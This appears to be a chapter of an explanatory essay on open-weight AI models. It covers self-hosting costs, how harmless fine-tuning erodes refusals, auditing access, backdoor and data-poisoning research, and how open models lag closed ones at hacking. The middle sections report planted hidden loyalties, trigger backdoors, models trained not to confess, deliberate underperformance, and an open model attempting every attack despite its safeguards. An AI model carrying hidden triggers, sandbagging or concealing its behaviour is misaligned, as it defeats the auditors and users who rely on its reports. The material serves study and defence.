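The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus for its own use with hardly any training. Its employees translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and many of the documents are confidential. In 2026 the canton's own computing centre installed a translation tool that runs on Apertus inside a closed system, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton keeps control of the documents and the technology.

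With an ordinary closed service, the customer sends each document to the host. A contract can limit what the host does with the text, which is adequate for much office work. Fine-tuning is riskier because the customer has to upload a whole collection of examples, which for a hospital might mean thousands of patient letters. A hospital that hosts its own model can train on those letters without sending them to anyone, but it has to secure the machines itself.

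### What self-hosting costs

NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* catalogue page lists 744 billion parameters, so the model takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token, which reduces the computation but not the memory, since the next token may need different ones. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least six GPUs, with 102 gigabytes to spare.

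The server also needs memory for the text it is processing. vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a guide to running the model on free server software, therefore recommends eight H200s for the one-byte version, or eight newer accelerators with 180 gigabytes each for the full context of a million tokens. The two-byte version needs more than one machine. A small model like the 8-billion-parameter Apertus takes only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single good graphics card.

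Whether buying the hardware pays off depends on how much it is used. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates the month in which the total cost of owning equals the total cost of paying for a service. It puts the hardware for the larger gpt-oss model at 30,000 dollars, with a capacity of 139.4 million tokens a month, or 220 tokens a second for eight hours a day over 22 days. The hardware for Kimi K2, a much larger model, costs 240,000 dollars.

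If a comparable paid service charged 10 dollars per million tokens (an invented price), an office that used the whole capacity of the gpt-oss machine would save 1,394 dollars a month and recover the machine's price in about 22 months, ignoring electricity and staff. At a tenth of that volume, it would take almost 18 years, much longer than the machine would last. A data centre that kept the same machine busy day and night would need only five or six months. An organisation with occasional requests and no confidential data has little reason to buy hardware, since it can use a closed service or rent an open-weight model from a cloud host.

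Staff can easily cost more than the hardware. Somebody has to install updates, keep the server running at night and notice when the answers get worse. Ticino has a computing centre with people who do this work, but a village council doesn't. Language projects also need people who can judge the output. A project in Burmese can rent accelerators from another country, but it can't measure its progress without Burmese speakers who have time to write and check test questions.

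### How much independence does a download give?

Supporters of national models often present them as a way to become independent of foreign technology companies, and CSCS calls its long-term goal "sovereign AI". A downloaded model gives some independence, since its developer can't withdraw it or raise its price. But a national model can still depend heavily on a foreign company. For SEA-LION-v4.8, Nvidia supplied the base models, the larger model that scored the answers, the training software and the chips. Even the Swiss developers built their training code on Nvidia's software.

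AI Singapore can change the supplier of its base model. It built earlier versions of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, as *OpenSeal* describes. Each change means repeating the training, and it will get better base models only if some company keeps releasing them. It is still in a much stronger position than OpenAI's fine-tuning customers, who can't take their trained models anywhere else.

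The original developer's choices are harder to undo. Nvidia's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous tokenizer did. Because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, it can take in about a fifth as much text in these languages, and processing a page takes roughly five times as many steps. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the model that convert tokens into numbers and back. *SEA-LION-v4.8* concludes that more training data can't fully make up for the tokenizer's inefficiency.

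Cultural gaps can also carry over from the original model to the adapted one. On the benchmark's test of Burmese culture, Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model scored zero, which means no better than guessing, both before and after 150 billion tokens of further training. The 120-billion-parameter model rose from zero to 37.68 after adaptation, so adaptation can narrow such a gap, but apparently not in every model. A political slant may carry over too, and it is easier to miss because a one-sided answer can be fluent and otherwise useful.

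Training a model from scratch doesn't remove bias either. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Its developers chose their sources carefully, but they still needed trillions of tokens of web text, which contains the prejudices of the people who wrote it.

### How harmless training weakens safeguards

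Anyone who fine-tunes a model may also damage its model-level safeguards by accident, and removing them on purpose is even easier. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, trained two small open-weight models on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, excluding any safety-related material. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests. In every combination of model and data, the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more requests than the original. One model complied with 73% or 82% of them depending only on the random numbers used in training, so a single test can be misleading.

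The loss of caution seems to come mainly from the content of the examples. When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, the model lost far less of its caution.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on harmless examples and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. They also tracked its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

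| Training of Llama 3.1 | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The full fine-tuning used a harsh training recipe, and after 5,000 examples the model did little better than guessing on MMLU. Few organisations would use such a model, so the last row is more worrying. An organisation that checked only general knowledge would see a loss of about three points and might approve the model, even though the model gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests. LoRA did less damage to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 9.1% after 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger ones may differ.

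The damaged models still seem to recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues inserted the internal signals from the last layer of a safety-trained Llama model into its fine-tuned copy, the copy regained almost all of its tendency to refuse. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant without impairing its ability to recognise harm.

The damage can therefore be repaired with few examples. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, further training on 10 examples of refusals eliminated unsafe answers after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Prevention may be less reliable. *DataRx* (2026) mixed randomly chosen safety examples into the training data and got very inconsistent protection. It also found that training for a specific task weakens safeguards, contrary to an earlier study that had considered such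 accidental weakening unlikely.

Medical models show the same problem, where it could hurt patients. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 in the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety declined in three families of medical models but improved in a fourth, UltraMedical.

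Closed fine-tuning services have had the same problem. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on harmless data. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4o-mini in 2025, at a cost of 17 to 38 dollars per training run, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. According to OpenAI's log, the company had evaluated the fine-tuned model against its usage policies before enabling it. This check is an advantage of a closed service, because a self-hosting organisation would have to run its own. It is an incomplete safeguard, though, as some of the fine-tuned model's answers were more toxic than the original's, including a death threat.

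Adapting a model safely to a new language is also difficult because most safety training is in English. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to languages with little digital text, partly preserved English safety behaviour by merging models, but warns that this is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* cites an open-weight model that gave unsafe answers to culturally framed requests in Hausa even though it appeared to handle the language well. Training on safety examples in African languages can help, depending on the model and the method. With open weights, Hausa speakers can do that training themselves, without waiting for a foreign developer to decide it is worth the expense.

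## What can outsiders inspect?

Guo and colleagues could move internal signals from one copy of Llama to another only because Meta had published the weights. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model may notice that it has become less cautious, but can't look inside it to find out why.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings. Asking a model questions can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce no failure, the model probably fails on fewer than one ordinary question in 1,000. But the test would almost certainly miss a failure triggered by a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little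 more than ask questions.

### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) and the freedom to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Access can also be partial, as when a service reveals the probability the model assigned to each token.

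Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, meaning they can inspect its weights and internal computations. Fully open models also come with much of the outside-the-box material, such as training code and data. The public has little more than black-box access to most closed models, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs.

| Auditor's question | Questions and answers only | Weights and activations | Training data and records |
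|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model memorised a text? | Yes, if it reproduces the text; a refusal settles nothing | How likely it is to reproduce each passage | Whether the text was in the data, but not whether the model retained it |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Only if a question happens to set it off | Suspicious words or topics, though a clean scan proves little | Suspicious examples, unless they look harmless |
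| What causes a bias? | That the model treats groups differently | Which internal signals the bias depends on | Which sources or human ratings may have taught it |
| Did test questions leak into training? | Suspiciously good scores on old questions | Unusually high probability for the exact wording | Copies of the questions |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, answer the same question differently. They consider black-box access the minimum for an audit, and often a good basis for one. It exposes no trade secrets, costs less than other methods, still works after the developer changes the model's design, and produces evidence about what the system does. They would decide whether an auditor needs more by treating the audit as a statistical test, which means stating the claim, setting acceptable error rates and working out what evidence the test requires.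 Outputs may be enough to check whether a hiring tool recommends men and women at similar rates, but not to show that a model has no hidden trigger. Cen and Alur agree that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions and working practices, but they doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training process.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

Authors who sue AI companies want to know whether a model contains their books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

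*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

The product is tiny unless every token's probability is close to 100%. Even at 90% per token, *p* is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, then moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation. This gave roughly 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely.

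Without token probabilities, an auditor would have to request a passage about 1,000 times to expect one exact copy if the model had a 0.1% chance of reproducing it each time. A closed developer could remove the need for these repeated requests by revealing the probabilities while keeping the weights secret. Using questions alone, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered large parts of some books from closed services, although most of its tests yielded a tenth of the book or less. The low results are hard to interpret because the model may not have memorised the book, or the service's safeguards may have blocked the output.

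### Searching for an unknown trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a flexible version by training Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models encouraged harmful action in about 70% of conversations with such users. Five fixed questioning techniques never exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user activated it. When the auditor knew the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

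Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that use a model's internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests such a method on other models. The auditor takes a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks at those where the activations differ most.

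Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. For this model, the ranking scored 0.78, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. A random order scored 0.18. For a model whose trigger was a literal deployment tag, the ranking scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain some. An auditor with a narrower collection might find less.

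Other methods search for the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the models. An attacker who knows the method can still defeat it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented the groundwork for a scanner of open-weight models. Haselhorst and colleagues say the scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned training examples. They found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

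The best evidence against Casper and colleagues comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat. The success rate rose to 58.0% when a second AI model wrote many pieces of text for the target model to continue outside the chat format. No tool that used the target model's internals did as well, and one that steered its activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

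This is a real but limited setback for the view that more access makes for better audits. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a useful tool or couldn't separate the tool's signal from the noise. The tool that performed best also needs more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Another weakness of these studies is that researchers had planted most of the behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. The political censorship that Haselhorst and colleagues looked for in two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, was not planted.

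### What the weights leave out

Researchers can learn from a model's weights how it produces a biased answer without learning where the bias came from. For example, a researcher might find that an internal signal for nationality changes a model's advice on loans. The cause could be web pages, the opinions of the people who rated the model's answers, or a deliberate choice by the developer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that hired an unrepresentative group of raters. An auditor who knew this would know which social biases to test for.

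Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues for fully open models on these grounds. James Landay, a director of the institute, says of releasing weights alone, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." The institute wants developers to release the code, the tools, and either the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. Otherwise, it argues, researchers can't study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions and can only observe the finished system from the outside. The institute is right that researchers need this information to trace the causes of a model's behavior, but the last claim goes too far, since Cooper and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues learned a good deal from the inside. Public data also makes it easier to detect leaked test questions. Anyone can search it for the questions in a mathematics exam before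 trusting a model's score, though the search may miss a translated or reworded copy.

Even when a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can't easily confirm that it used that data and nothing else. In theory, the developer could supply a cryptographic proof. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs currently require too much computation for training runs with billions of parameters. The alternative is to repeat the training, which for Apertus would mean processing 15 trillion tokens.

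### Training data that looks harmless

Access to the complete training data makes some backdoors easy to catch. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of their training conversations for signs of danger. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, so were five of the seven with the highest rating. When one in 32 was poisoned, so was one of the three with the highest rating. These counts are tiny, but a single flagged conversation could prompt an investigation.

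Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe a much harder case in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 plain lists with no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

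Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the number task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for the share of the hidden trait that appears when a prompt includes the trigger:

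*L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))*

*nₚ* is the number of poisoned examples, *n꜀* the number of clean ones, and *q* ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises *L* to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

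An auditor who read the poisoned lists, or trained a test model on them alone, would have approved them. To find the backdoor, the auditor would have needed the whole mixture, the means to train a model on it and some reason to try the name Michael. The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and poisoned data they made themselves, and they did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

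### Auditors chosen by a closed developer

A closed developer can show an auditor more than most open-weight developers show anyone, including the training data and internal test results. Government institutes such as AISI and contracted auditors sometimes receive versions with the safeguards switched off, so they can test what the model could do for a user who got past its refusals and filters. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used a "helpful-only" version of Claude to write training conversations for their suspect models.

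Auditors can get deep access without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a remote interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the developer's servers. The auditor could first develop the tests on a mock model. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still unsolved when they wrote. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site.

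Cen and Alur describe three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the developer, external auditors are independent but hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are neither employed nor hired by it. In a voluntary arrangement, the developer chooses the external auditor and negotiates the scope of the work. It can also require confidentiality, which may limit what the auditor can publish. Financial auditors accept confidentiality too, but American law restricts their conflicts of interest and an oversight board sets their standards. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024 and expected developers to limit access unless the law required them to grant it.

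Readers usually have to take an audit of a closed model on trust, because they can't repeat the tests, see what the auditor had to leave out, or confirm which version the auditor examined. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors at least disclose their access and methods. With an open-weight model, a sceptic can download the same file and rerun the experiment.

Even privileged access doesn't guarantee that an audit will reach the right conclusion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. That sample is too small to estimate how often such audits succeed. The researchers also tried several promising techniques only after the team had learned which models were underperforming.

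### Do many eyes make a model safer?

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software, that the more people can examine a program, the sooner someone finds its faults. Much research depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, so inspecting an open model can also expose weaknesses in closed ones.

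But outsiders may not have inspected a model even when they are allowed to. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody has a practical way to test the thousands of open-weight models at scale, and that even Hugging Face can struggle to find the ones that break its rules. They also read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss report described testing the model against deliberate tampering. This finding covers what developers reported and doesn't measure how many outsiders examined the models. Training data is a clearer example. Casper and colleagues cite outside audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used public datasets, but only after many developers had adopted the data.

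A fault in a model may be spread over millions of weights, whereas a fault in an ordinary program can usually be traced to a line of code and corrected. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a nine-token Latin trigger that switches it from English to French. Partway through the model, the trigger's signal takes a form that a search for language-related patterns would miss. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified similar triggers almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. Retraining can also backfire. Haselhorst and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a backdoor left its trigger better hidden.

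## What changes when a dangerous capability can be downloaded?

Anyone who can inspect a model's weights can also copy them. Once a developer publishes a model, people download it and post copies on other sites. Some also post versions they have compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Others run the model on their own machines without posting anything, and the developer never learns about them.

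A recall would have to reach every copy. If 1,000 people each have a copy, and a recall independently has a 99% chance of eliminating each one, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A single surviving copy is enough to undo the recall, because it can easily be copied again. A download site can search for exact copies by their digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the search misses every modified version.

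When a site bans a downloadable image model, users can post it elsewhere. In 2025 the sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, and the news site 404 Media reported that users then posted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

Hardware still limits private use, since the largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive accelerators. This may deter amateurs, but criminals can rent such servers or hijack someone else's. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems, according to 日本時事新聞's news article on the institute's tests, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

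### How far behind are the open models?

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. This is how long defenders have to prepare. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the closed model that scores about as well as the open one, and comparing their release dates.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) applied this method to GLM-5.2 and to V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular hacking skill. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million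 tokens each.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

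AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range strictly applies only to GLM-5.2, because V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network.

The open models were also cheaper:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
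| The same run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. Low prices help attackers by letting them try again. One Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro, though more attempts don't help if the model can never get past a particular step.

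UK AISI lists several limits. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI used fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. The results apply only to hacking.

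In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI also warned that the July study couldn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

### Kimi K3, the first open model to finish the network attack

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known security holes in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit.

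K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result on this test, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

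An attacker can make up for a low success rate, such as one in ten, by repeating the attempt. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success and 22 runs give 90%. The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with anything from 0.3% to 45%. On a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers of the public services had those safeguards on. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. For someone planning a crime, the practical difference between K3 and a closed service was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and K3 may even have been more useful.

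### GLM-5.3 closes much of the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for further safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the lab had trained the model to find security holes by having it practise in controlled environments.

On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic published the analysis by Fasano and colleagues, in which GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's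 weights in late August, so the lag on this test was under five months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no product to sell, also found a large jump. It scored GLM-5.3 at 8.34 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on 8 of the 41 tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none.

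The Japanese institute almost published the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 in its first test. According to 日本時事新聞, the testers read the logs and found that the model had submitted no code for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings that controlled whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, submissions rose from 19 to 181 and every task received a mark. The institute couldn't tell how much each setting had contributed.

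| Model | Tester | Attempts per task | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, first setup | 1 | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, corrected setup | 1 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 3, combined | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Best of 3 | About 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's institute | 1 | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, corrected setup | 1 | 21% |

A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the model is open-weight, because a user can keep changing the setup until it works. The complete GLM-5.3 test took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, so many people could afford to experiment.

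Estimates of the lag depend on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines several hacking tests. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own results, which vary by test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security holes and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so there was no lag. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, Mythos 5's lead grew with time. It completed 181 exploit tasks to GLM-5.3's 105 in two hours, and 247 to 130 in six.

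One possible reason for the difference is that some tests have become too easy. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored similarly on tests where both were near the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. A lag measured on an easy test will be too short, so harder tests are a better guide to how long defenders have.

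### From test scores to victims

All of these results come from laboratories. ExploitBench tests the model's code by running it, which gives much stronger evidence than a written description of an attack. But it runs V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser. The security holes are also public, so the model's training data may have included the solutions. Japan's institute therefore states that its results don't show that the model can break into a real browser or find unknown holes.

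The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions, using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents and required several dependent stages (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

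Irregular also hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized during training helped the model. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what was changed, which is a different skill from finding a flaw that was always there. Closed models also benefited from memorized code, so the problem is with the test as much as with GLM-5.3.

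Z.ai's own searches are better evidence that the model can find unknown vulnerabilities. The company reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) lists 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high, a difference that matters when deciding what to repair first.

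There is much less evidence of actual harm. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model as easily as on an open one. So the case shows that attackers automate their work with open-source tools, but it doesn't show that they needed downloadable weights. The hijacked cloud systems in the Japanese report are a clearer example of open-weight models being misused, though the report gives no figures for the damage.

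Six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, but criminals need time to adopt a new tool. The tests justify preparing for more attacks, though they don't show how many there will be.

### Why a short lag matters more in biology

In hacking, a lag of a few months is valuable because defenders can use it to repair software. If a model made it much easier to produce a dangerous pathogen, four months' warning would be of limited use, because biology has no equivalent fix. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval.

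The lag in biology may already be short. In the OpenAI test of laboratory troubleshooting described earlier, open-weight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to both the best closed model and human experts. That was one test, and AISI warns against applying its own hacking results to other fields.

Even if a model scores well on such a test, someone who wants to cause an outbreak also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a downloaded model supplies only advice. That advice can help with failed experiments, where a beginner is likely to get stuck, but nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to an open-weight model. The case for caution is that the disaster could be very large and a released model can't be recalled. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster will therefore disagree about the release too, and hacking tests can't settle that dispute.

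### Sexual images made with downloaded models

Harm from downloadable image models is far better documented. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000 models adapted to imitate particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of these models. The victims ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

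Most of these models use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little computing power and also helps hospitals and language projects. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The download counts don't show how many images people made or whether every image was sexual, but many of the models' descriptions signalled that they were intended for sexual images. Because people make the images privately, no host sees their requests.

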